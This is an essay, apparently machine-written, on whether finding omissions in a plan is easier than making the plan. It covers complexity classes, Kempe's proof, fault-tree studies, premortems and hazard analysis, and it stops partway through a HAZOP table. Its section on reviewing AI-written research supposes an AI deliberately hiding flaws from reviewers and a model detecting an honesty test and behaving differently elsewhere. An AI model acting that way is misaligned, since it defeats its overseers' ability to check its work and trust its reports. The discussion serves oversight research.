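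The choice of evidence matters too. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that splitting claims about breaking news helped verification when annotators had picked out evidence for each part. Repeating all the evidence for every part didn't help and often made verification worse. The film arguments also had separate evidence for each subclaim, but the person who selected it was arguing for the claim, whereas these annotators had no side to defend. Someone arguing for a claim could choose only relevant quotes and still leave out the passage that matters.

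*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing omissions directly. AI judges compared an answer with a reference answer and decided whether it was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. In one dataset, the partly supported answers contained only half of what the reference covered. Judges that split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than judges with a general rubric. When checking claim by claim, GPT-4.1 identified 16 percent of the incomplete answers, and the stronger Opus 4.6 identified about 56 percent.

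Splitting the reference instead and checking whether the answer covered each part raised those figures to 87 and 95 percent. When the flaw was a common misconception stated in the answer, checking the answer claim by claim worked at least as well as the rubric. The judges who checked claim by claim saw both the answer and the reference, so a restricted view can't explain why they missed the omissions. Their procedure gave them no list of what the answer should contain. The reference supplied that list, which served as a coverage certificate, but a reviewer of the hospital's plan has no equivalent.

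Zhang constructed the incomplete answers mechanically, and some were still good answers. In a check of 60 hand-labelled items, nine of the supposedly incomplete answers counted as fully supported because they were correct, though not exhaustive. Measured against those labels, claim-by-claim judging did slightly better than the rubric.

Some AI systems that write proofs now combine narrow checks with a reading of the whole. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), separate reviews cover the parts of a long proof, and then several reviewers read the original problem and the complete document as a single argument. Sections that each look right can still fail together, for instance because one omits a case. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve. In the film experiment, only the experts had read the whole text, and the expert who wrote the rebuttals could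 reply only in quotes.

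## Whether finding an omission is as hard as making the plan

If someone had pointed out the gap in the argument about the banned film, Ought's judges could have confirmed it in a minute. Similarly, once a pharmacist mentions that the old system prints the restocking list for the hospital's drug cabinets, the project manager can confirm it with one phone call. Thinking of the cabinets unprompted is harder, and the manager can't rule out other gaps of this kind with a phone call.

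"Checking a plan" can therefore mean three tasks: recognising an omission that somebody has pointed out, finding one, and showing that none remains. People who disagree about whether checking is easier than planning often have different tasks in mind.

### The three tasks in symbols

A scenario *s* is one complete way circumstances could turn out, and *W*(*p*, *s*) means "plan *p* works in scenario *s*". The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

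| Task | Given | Question | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a named omission | *p* and *s* | ¬*W*(*p*, *s*)? | P |
| Finding an omission | *p* | ∃*s* ¬*W*(*p*, *s*)? | NP |
| Certifying that none remains | *p* | ∀*s* *W*(*p*, *s*)? | coNP |
| Making a sound plan | neither | ∃*p* ∀*s* *W*(*p*, *s*)? | Σ₂ᵖ |

This notation covers missing cases and unconsidered consequences. A wrong framing is a fault in *W* itself, because the team has misdescribed what it means for the plan to work.

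The last column holds only if plans and scenarios have short descriptions and a computer can quickly work out whether a given plan works in a given scenario. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The classes are:

- P contains the yes/no questions that a computer can answer quickly.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A scenario in which the plan fails is such a proof.
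- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. The same failing scenario proves that the plan is not sound.
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, a quick check succeeds?" Producing a good plan doesn't settle such a question quickly, because somebody still has to check the plan in every scenario.

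A plan is sound exactly when no scenario defeats it, so a reviewer who never missed anything could use a single search to either find a failing scenario or certify the plan. A real reviewer who finds a failing scenario can show it to others, but one who finds none may have missed one.

### Plans that have to work blind

Researchers in automated planning study the problem in the last row of the table as conformant planning. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking*, define it as finding a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal however the uncertain effects of those actions turn out. The starting situation can also be uncertain, and the formal definition in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) requires the plan to work from every possible initial state.

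*Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming* uses a well-known example. A lavatory contains a bomb that may or may not be armed. Dunking it in the toilet may or may not disarm it, but flushing the toilet afterwards certainly will. You have time for two actions and can't tell at any point whether the bomb is armed. Dunking it twice might work, but fails if the bomb starts out armed and is still armed after both dunkings. Dunking and then flushing is the only two-action plan that always works.

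*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves results that match the table. They apply to plans of a fixed length in settings where a computer can quickly tell whether an action is possible. Deciding whether there is a plan that could work with some luck is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Checking that a given plan always works is coNP-complete, and deciding whether such a plan exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

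A critic's search can therefore be formally easier than planning if these classes differ, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The classes describe the hardest cases, so a particular plan may still be easy to make or hard to check.

The gap also depends on how many plans there are to choose from. If a plan has a fixed number of steps and takes one action at a time, there are few enough candidates to check each one. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* shows that planning then drops to a class only slightly above NP and coNP. If a plan can have any length, finding one is provably intractable. Checking a given plan stays in coNP, but the plan may be enormously long.

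### A million scenarios

Twenty yes/no conditions, such as whether the power stays on and whether the nurses can log in, give 1,048,576 (2²⁰) scenarios. A computer that takes one second per scenario would need about twelve days to try them all. With forty conditions, it would need about 35,000 years.

Better methods don't try every scenario, but until recently many computer scientists assumed that even the best method must take exponential time in the worst case. They based this on 3SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The search for an omission can take this form, with a satisfying choice describing a scenario in which the plan fails. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve 3SAT in time 2^(ε*n*).

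The hypothesis is false. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with a running time of

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. An older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm gets the exponent down to *n*^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that many earlier results about the difficulty of other problems survive under this weaker assumption with only slightly smaller exponents.

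None of this helps a hospital with forty conditions. Majdoddin (2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*) improved the analysis of Anthropic's method and still estimated that it would beat the best existing algorithms on general 3SAT problems only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with more than two billion digits.

### Who lists the scenarios?

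These results all assume that somebody has supplied the scenarios. If none of the hospital's twenty conditions concerns the restocking list, a computer can search all 1,048,576 combinations without coming across the cabinets. Let *S* be the set of scenarios that the team wrote down and *S*\* the set of everything that could happen. The computer can establish

∀*s* ∈ *S*: *W*(*p*, *s*),

but patients depend on the same statement about *S*\*.

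Suppose somebody adds a twenty-first condition, that the old system prints the restocking list. This doubles the number of scenarios to 2,097,152, but the search can now find the flaw because somebody has done the hard part, which was thinking of the condition.

Planning researchers face a version of this problem when they decide what to put into a model. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* says that the toilets in the bomb puzzle could have colours, which the planner could safely ignore. But it adds that a computer will generally have trouble working out which facts are relevant, because this itself involves intractable problems. That difficulty concerns facts already described to the computer, whereas the restocking list isn't in the hospital team's model at all.

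In *Program analysis is harder than verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) drew a similar contrast between finding true statements about a program and checking supplied ones. They proved that the two tasks are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, and that finding is strictly harder when it is infinite. With a finite set, one can in principle find the true statements by checking each in turn. This suggests why a reviewer with a checklist is in a better position than one who is asked whether anything is missing, although the theorem doesn't cover hospital plans.

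Certifying that a list of failure modes is complete is no harder than writing a complete list. As a commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out, anyone who can produce an exhaustive list can check someone else's by producing their own and comparing the two. Observation 2 in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* suggests that, without outside information, certifying a list isn't much easier than writing one either.

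This doesn't apply to plans. A reviewer who made a separate plan for the hospital would learn little from finding that it differed from the original, since two sound plans can look quite different. If neither plan mentioned the cabinets, comparing the two wouldn't reveal the omission.

### The dispute over verification and generation

In the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who have thought about NP often wrongly conclude that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Because NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, he says the evidence supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

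His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program can show that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, you don't know whether it will ever stop.

A commenter replied that someone who asks for a halting program doesn't need to judge every possible program. They can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a clearer one. The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

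Another reply to Wentworth's post supports this view. The customer could ask the programmer for a proof that the program halts, and send back any proof that was too hard to follow. Such help can matter a great deal with large numbers. It is easy to multiply two secret primes, but hard to tell from a very large product that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who multiplied the primes reveals them, anyone can check. A small example is 10,403, which may look prime until someone points out that it equals 101 × 103.

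The counter-reply was that asking again doesn't help much against an adversary. A reviewer has to judge every submitted plan correctly, and someone trying to deceive them can look for a plan that seems perfectly clear but is wrong. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

The first commenter accepted that a defender has a harder job than an attacker, who can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. But they thought the flaw would be easy to confirm once somebody had found it. It's very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it does, and AI systems could help by making such claims. As evidence, the commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code.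 In the entries they had looked at, laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly after somebody pointed it out.

Wentworth's side answered that if nobody could recognise certain flaws even when told about them, we would mostly fail to notice those too. That is a fair warning about the contest, but the other side had a good response, which was that we can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to verify and see whether the harder ones are common. Software also allows a direct test, since anyone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in.

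Another commenter suggested splitting the dispute into two claims that are probably both true. Doing something for every input is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is one. In terms of the three tasks, Wentworth is right that certifying can be harder than making, and his critic is right that recognising is usually easy. Neither claim shows how hard it is to find an omission in a particular plan.

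The planner has an advantage that the complexity classes don't capture. A planner can stick to methods and situations they understand, while a reviewer has to judge whatever the planner chose. An experienced pharmacist could write a cautious plan for moving medication orders and still struggle to assess a clever plan from a software company. For the same reason, programmers often find it easier to write code than to work out whether somebody else's is correct.

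Reviewers can reduce this advantage somewhat by limiting what they accept. Most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it's hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which harmful content is much harder to write. The hospital could similarly refuse any plan that switches off the old system on the first weekend. If the old system ran for another week, it would still print a restocking list, even though nobody had thought of the cabinets. This precaution has its own risks, because the list might be out of date and the staff would have to keep two sets of records in agreement. But it could limit the harm from omissions that no reviewer has found.

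### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a case in which the proof failed.

Kempe's idea was to remove one region with at most five neighbours, colour the rest of the map, and then put the region back. (Every map has such a region.) If the neighbours use only three colours, the region can take the fourth. The hardest case is a region with five neighbours that use all four colours. Going round the region, call them:

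- A, red
- B, blue
- C, yellow
- D, green
- E, blue

Kempe wanted to free blue by recolouring both B and E. To recolour B, he took the group of regions that can be reached from B through only blue and green regions. Swapping blue and green throughout that group turns B green and keeps bordering regions different colours. The swap doesn't free blue if the group includes D, because D would turn blue. Kempe showed that if an easier recolouring isn't available, a path of red and yellow regions joins A to C and cuts B off from D. Likewise, a path of red and green regions joins A to D and cuts E off from C, so a blue–yellow swap can turn E yellow without turning C blue. Blue is then free for the missing region.

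Each swap works on its own, but the two paths can cross at a red region. The first swap may then turn some of the green regions on the second path blue. That breaks the barrier between E and C, so the second swap can turn C blue. Kempe overlooked this case. The hospital's omission is similar, because switching off the old system removes something the nightly restocking depends on.

Heawood's example was a map of 25 regions, and mathematicians later found examples with only nine. Anyone who knows the method can check one with coloured pencils. Heawood's map took eleven years to find, and the theorem had no correct proof until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed one with the help of a computer.

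The history partly supports each side. The critic of Wentworth's post is right that a flaw can be easy to recognise once somebody names it. But asking Kempe for a clearer argument would not have helped, because his argument already seemed clear and he was not trying to fool anyone. A reviewer who checked each swap separately would have passed both. Kempe's mistake was to claim that one could make both swaps, and a reviewer could see it only by considering how the first swap affected the second.

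In this case, finding the omission took far less time than finding a proof that worked, which fits the idea that criticism is easier than planning. But we can't infer how much effort went into looking for the error from the eleven years it lasted. Perhaps few people looked closely at a proof that everyone accepted. The example is also famous partly because the flaw is easy to demonstrate, so it can't show that most overlooked cases are easy to recognise.

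### Skills that a reviewer doesn't have

People often find an omission by suddenly thinking of it. In *Intuition*, Harth argues that all thinking is mostly hidden, so such flashes are not a special kind of thinking. We speak of intuition only when we can't explain the result afterwards. A mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The mathematician will then cite the proof, although it can't have produced the feeling.

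Harth describes a person's abilities as a library of "primitives", operations that the brain performs without the person being aware of the steps. Most people have one for predicting where a ball will land. A computer scientist may know a large power of two immediately, while someone else has to calculate it by multiplying. A chess master can see that a position is promising.

Factored cognition can divide a question into smaller ones, but it can't divide a primitive, a mental step that a person has to do in one go. Each person in an HCH tree has to take such a step to answer their own question once the answers from below arrive, and so does the judge of a debate between AI systems when assessing the final statement. A tree can either help people learn new primitives, which is hard to do in short, separate sessions, or rely on the ones they already have. Starting with an expert gives the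 tree a better set of primitives, but Harth doubts that the tree could expand it much.

Suppose the hospital gives a hundred copies of its project manager fifteen minutes each to say what the plan might have missed. If the manager has never worked in a pharmacy, all hundred may overlook the cabinets, which a single pharmacist might think of immediately. The copies could spend a round deciding which questions to ask, but they would choose them using the same experience.

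Harth's argument is about skills, though, and people can make up for some missing skills by gathering information. The manager doesn't need a pharmacist's instincts to ask every department what it receives from the old system. A tree of people might find the restocking list this way, but only if they could make phone calls as well as read the plan, and if one of them thought to ask.

Many small checks may not be enough to evaluate plans that an AI system proposes by intuition. Such checks work well for confirming an omission that somebody has named, but finding it may take the same kind of hidden skill that produced the plan, so the reviewers would also need some trained intuition. A second AI system could propose possible failures as freely as the first proposes plans, and people could then check each one. This would help people find omissions, but it would not show that none remained.

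### Judging research plans written by AI

The dispute matters for AI safety because one proposal is to have AI systems do much of the safety research while people judge the results. The commenter who defended verification on Wentworth's post had this kind of delegation in mind, and argued that reviewers needn't catch every problem. As with fraud, the commenter said, a meaningful chance of catching each one is enough.

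A meaningful chance of being caught can deter a system that is deliberately hiding something and has something to lose. It does much less to prevent honest omissions, because a planner can't be deterred from leaving out something it never considered. Suppose a research plan has five serious omissions, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will find all five only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). That may be good enough for a repeatable experiment but not for an irreversible decision.

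*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes a more optimistic case. Sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve but little time to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but almost anyone can quickly tell whether it is working. Sudoku, like Ramanujan's street puzzle, comes with a full statement of what a solution has to satisfy. The website example is weaker because a user who sees that photos load can't tell from this whether a stranger has access to private messages. The VA's vendor relied on a similarly limited test of its prescription data.

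Research plans have parts of both sorts. Suppose an AI system proposes to test a model's honesty with 1,000 questions and approve the model if it answers at least 990 truthfully. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and the answers, but the plan doesn't consider whether the model might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. If a reviewer thinks of this, the team can test for it by disguising some questions and comparing the results.

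Other omissions have no such test. If the plan assumes that a method will keep working on much more capable models, a reviewer may suspect that it won't, but nobody can run the experiment until those models exist. If the reviewer names a specific way the method could fail, experts may still disagree about whether it's real. Then even recognising an omission is hard, and we can't learn much from the easy software examples.

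Another commenter on Wentworth's post asked what people should do with an AI system that can point out problems but can't be trusted when it reports that everything is fine. They could fix each problem and ask again, and the plan would probably improve every time. But when the system stopped finding problems, they would still have to rely on an assurance they couldn't trust. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, a medical test can easily avoid all false positives by never reporting the disease, or all false negatives by always reporting it, but avoiding both is much harder.

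## Why people overlook missing possibilities, and what imagining failure adds

When people read a list of risks, they tend to think about the risks on it rather than any it leaves out. Psychologists have measured this tendency by removing large parts of a list and asking people to estimate how much the remaining entries accounted for.

### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why cars fail to start. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Each listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals or a seat-belt problem in 1974 cars. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems".

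Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment and its results in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of 93 people saw the full tree of reasons a car might not start, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were told in the instructions that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. People estimated how many delays each branch caused out of every 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start.

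People who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39.0 of every 100 delays and "all other problems" for 7.8. Removing those three branches from the diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so people who didn't see them should have put about 46.8 delays under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 there.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table shows how many delays out of 100 each group assigned to "all other problems". The fourth column, calculated from their data, shows what people would have answered if they had forgotten the missing branches entirely and scaled up the rest to total 100.

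| Group | Branches removed | Answer with the full tree | If they forgot the missing branches | Actual answer | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The first group of students answered almost as if the missing branches didn't exist. The second group did slightly better, but its tree lacked the battery, which people with the full tree had blamed more than anything else. Most drivers have heard of flat batteries, so these students probably knew about the missing cause but didn't give it enough weight when it wasn't in the tree.

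Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 delays they should have moved to "all other problems", or 41 percent, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so some of the difference may be chance. Even if the difference is real, the mechanics' answers were still well short of consistent, despite their 15 years of repairing cars.

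The "consistent answer" comes from the answers of other people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked it against actual breakdowns. The comparison also assumes that the groups were similar to begin with. So the experiment shows that the answers depended on what was on the page, but it doesn't show which group was closest to the truth.

A second study found the same pattern. People who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people judged it to be. Reviewers may therefore not notice when a list of risks is too short. If a hospital team left out half the ways its computer switch could fail, the switch might look safer without the list looking less complete.

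### Competing explanations

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They cite earlier research on people living on flood plains, whose recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. They also describe a study in which people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers had printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. (The researchers note that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the mistake.)

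On this account, the students gave "all other problems" too few delays because those words didn't remind them of anything in particular. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other possible explanations, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the cover story was and separately observed people coming up with causes.

Ambiguity would matter if people were unsure which causes belonged to which branch. Someone who saw no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. They would have thought of the missing cause but put it in the wrong place, so the experiment would exaggerate how much people overlook. Credibility would matter if people assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. That assumption is often sensible, but it's dangerous for a reviewer whose job is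 to find what the author left out.

These explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer who fails to think of missing causes needs prompts, while one who trusts the author too much may just need a warning that the list could be badly incomplete. The original instructions included only a mild warning that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

*Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In its basic form, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

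P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s*, the "support" for a description, is how strong the evidence for it seems. Splitting a description into its parts tends to increase its support. "All other problems" therefore seems less likely than "a starting problem, an ignition problem, mischief or anything else", even when the two cover the same causes.

When the first shortened fault tree left several causes unnamed under "all other problems", that label kept roughly 19 percent of the support the causes had when listed. People who saw the full tree attributed 46.8 delays to those causes and 53.3 to battery, fuel and engine together, a ratio of 0.88. With the shortened tree, the ratio was 14.0 to 85.7, or 0.16, which is about 19 percent of 0.88. The same calculation gives 19 percent for the other group of students and 35 percent for the mechanics. The match between the two student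 groups may be luck, since these are averages from different people. The calculation also does not explain why the support disappears, and availability could be part of the reason.

In the original experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. An author can therefore direct a reviewer's attention without saying anything false. If the hospital team used five lines for different import errors and one for "other problems", reviewers would probably worry too much about imports.

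### How much experience helps

The mechanics' results suggest that knowledge helps somewhat, and later work supports this. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* calls the failure to adjust for missing branches "pruning bias". In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully.

Experts also leave things out of their own analyses. Slovic and colleagues give several examples:

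- The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.
- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, because the cables controlling the plant's safety systems ran too close together.
- Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss went up.

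In each of these examples, one part affects another, which is easy to miss when specialists consider the parts separately. The hospital's drug cabinets are similar. The researchers chose their examples because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts overlook a serious danger.

### Producing a list from scratch

A reviewer who distrusts the author's list could put it aside and write another one. In the early 1980s, Charles Gettys and colleagues studied a similar task by asking people to think of possible actions in response to realistic problems. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report on this research, calls this "act generation". The task is only to come up with options, which a decision maker can evaluate later.

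In several studies, college students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. In one of them, researchers offered substantial money for good performance, but the students came up with neither more actions nor better ones.

Paying the students didn't help, which suggests that laziness wasn't the main problem. If they could have found the missing actions by trying a little harder, the money should have made a difference. For the same reason, a hospital that tells its reviewers to be more thorough, or pays them for extra hours, may see little improvement unless it also gives them something new to think about.

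These studies are about thinking of actions, whereas a reviewer has to think of failures. Both tasks require people to come up with the possibilities themselves, but some people may be better at one than the other. For example, someone who can't think of a good way to move medication orders may still know how it can go wrong, having seen three hospitals do it badly.

People also have trouble telling how much they don't know. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time, not the roughly 99 percent those odds imply. The researchers think a major reason is that people don't realise how many shaky assumptions their knowledge rests on. The same weakness could make a reviewer too sure that a list is complete, though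 the experiment didn't test this.

### The premortem

A premortem is a meeting, held while a plan can still be changed, in which a team assumes that the plan has failed and writes down why. The name comes from the post-mortem, an examination to find out why a patient died.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The exercise in *The Pre-Mortem* (Klein, 2003) takes about an hour and begins with a team that already knows the plan. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster, and that the team members are no longer speaking to one another. The crystal ball doesn't show why, so everyone writes down reasons for the failure. The team then collects the reasons and looks for ways to improve the plan. PHF's *Pre Mortem Analysis*, a guide for public health workers, adds that the exercise needs a strong facilitator.

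When a manager asks whether a plan could fail, the team can say that it looks fine. They can't give that answer if the manager asks them to imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. This may also make it easier to speak up, because a junior pharmacist who suggests a problem is doing what the manager asked and doesn't have to oppose the plan.

### What the 1989 experiment tested

Supporters of premortems often cite an experiment on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published the experiment in 1989.

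Looking back on an event differs from looking ahead because the event is in the past and because we know that it happened. Mitchell and colleagues varied these two factors separately, asking people to explain an outcome that was either certain or merely possible, and in either the past or the future. People gave fuller explanations when they took the outcome to be certain. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future had little effect by itself.

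If that holds for plans, the crystal ball adds little. A leader could say "this plan will certainly fail next month" and expect much the same result as from "this plan failed last month". Asking "What might go wrong?" would work less well, because it leaves open the possibility that nothing will.

The experiment has since acquired a stronger reputation than it deserves. Klein wrote in a 2007 article that it found prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so their experiment can't show that people identified more reasons correctly.

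A count of reasons can't show whether a premortem helped a team find omissions. Suppose a plan has ten real failure modes, and a team lists ten possible failures, six of them real. A premortem then adds three entries, making the list 30 percent longer. If all three are real, recall rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If all three are false alarms, recall stays at 0.6 and precision falls from 0.6 to 0.46.

### A test with a pandemic plan

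Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, compared premortems with other ways of reviewing a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 (swine flu) under five conditions, including a premortem, a request for arguments for and against the plan, and a request for only arguments against it. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either request for arguments.

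The comparison with arguments against the plan is the most informative because those students also had to look for faults. The larger drop therefore can't come merely from focusing on the negatives. Something about assuming failure seems to have made the plan look worse.

But people can lose confidence without finding more omissions. A student might lose confidence after noticing a serious gap, or simply after spending several minutes imagining a disaster. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. In their example, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might cause contamination. The scientists soon regretted raising it, as public debate turned to ever more frightening scenarios.

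A method that lowers people's confidence will still often make them more accurate, because people are usually too sure of themselves. When people give a range that they think has a 98 percent chance of containing some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time, but Slovic and colleagues report that it does so 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers each predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it.

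But it will do so for the wrong reason if it reduces confidence in good and bad plans equally. Hospital staff choosing between two plans need to know which one has the serious flaw and what to fix, and a general feeling of unease doesn't help with either.

A better test would use some plans with known omissions and some without. One group would do a premortem, and another would spend the same time listing what could go wrong. The researchers would count how many of the known omissions each group found and how many false alarms it raised. If premortems worked as claimed, the premortem group would find more of the omissions without raising many more false alarms, regardless of any change in confidence.

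### A premortem at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's project team holds a premortem a week before the switch. The leader asks everyone to imagine that it is Monday morning, the weekend was a disaster, and the director wants an explanation.

The team members first write down the obvious reasons, such as a failed import or nurses who couldn't log in. Then somebody imagines the weekend hour by hour, remembers that patients arrive at night, and asks what happened to those who came in after the export. The team could already have found this missing case, because it knew when the export would run, when the old system would be switched off, and that the emergency department never closes. The premortem gives people a reason to put these facts together.

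Imagining failure might also expose the wrong framing, because someone asked to imagine a disaster will probably think of harm to patients before record counts.

The cabinet problem is harder to foresee, because the team can't learn where the restocking list comes from by imagining failure. Somebody might still write "another department was relying on the old system", which is vague but gives the team a reason to call other departments before the weekend. If nobody thinks of other departments, the team could list many plausible reasons for failure and still miss the one that empties the cabinets on Sunday.

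## Engineering methods for finding unlisted failure modes

A premortem relies on the team to think of reasons for failure. Safety engineers usually give people more specific prompts by dividing a system into parts, steps or commands and asking the same few questions about each one. Someone who can't answer "What have we missed?" may still be able to say what would happen if a particular file arrived late.

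*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports more than 100 safety analysis techniques in industry, but analysts regularly use only a few. Three of these techniques show how the prompts work.

### Parts, flows and commands

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals use it. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of the process, then lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, its probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

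RPN = severity × probability × detectability.

At our hospital, an FMEA of step 2 would probably expose the false claim about record counts, because somebody would have to write down how the comparison could fail.

A listed failure can also get too little attention because of its score. Shebl and colleagues call multiplying the scores invalid, since the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the first failure rises to 256 and the second only to 216.

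In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a system could depart from its design. The team usually has a leader and five or six analysts, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). The analysts combine guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" with each flow in the design. For a cooling water pipe, "no" means no water arrives, and "reverse" means the water runs backwards. The team then works out what could cause each departure and what would follow from it.

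Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, deals with commands. Its supporters argue that many accidents in complex systems happen while every part is working as designed. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of which people and machines control which others. For each command on the diagram, called a control action, they consider whether it could cause a hazard if the controller:

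- doesn't give it;
- gives it wrongly, or when it isn't safe;
- gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.

### Guide words applied to the hospital's export

Step 1 of the hospital's plan is to export all active medication orders from the old system on Friday night. The flow here consists of orders moving from the old system to the new one. A HAZOP team might fill in a table like this:

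| Guide word | Departure from the plan | What the team might find |
|---|---|---|
| No | No orders reach the file | The export can fail, but the record count in step 2 would catch this |
| More | The file holds too many orders | Drugs that a doctor has stopped could start again on Saturday |
| Less | The file holds too few orders | One ward still keeps some orders on paper |
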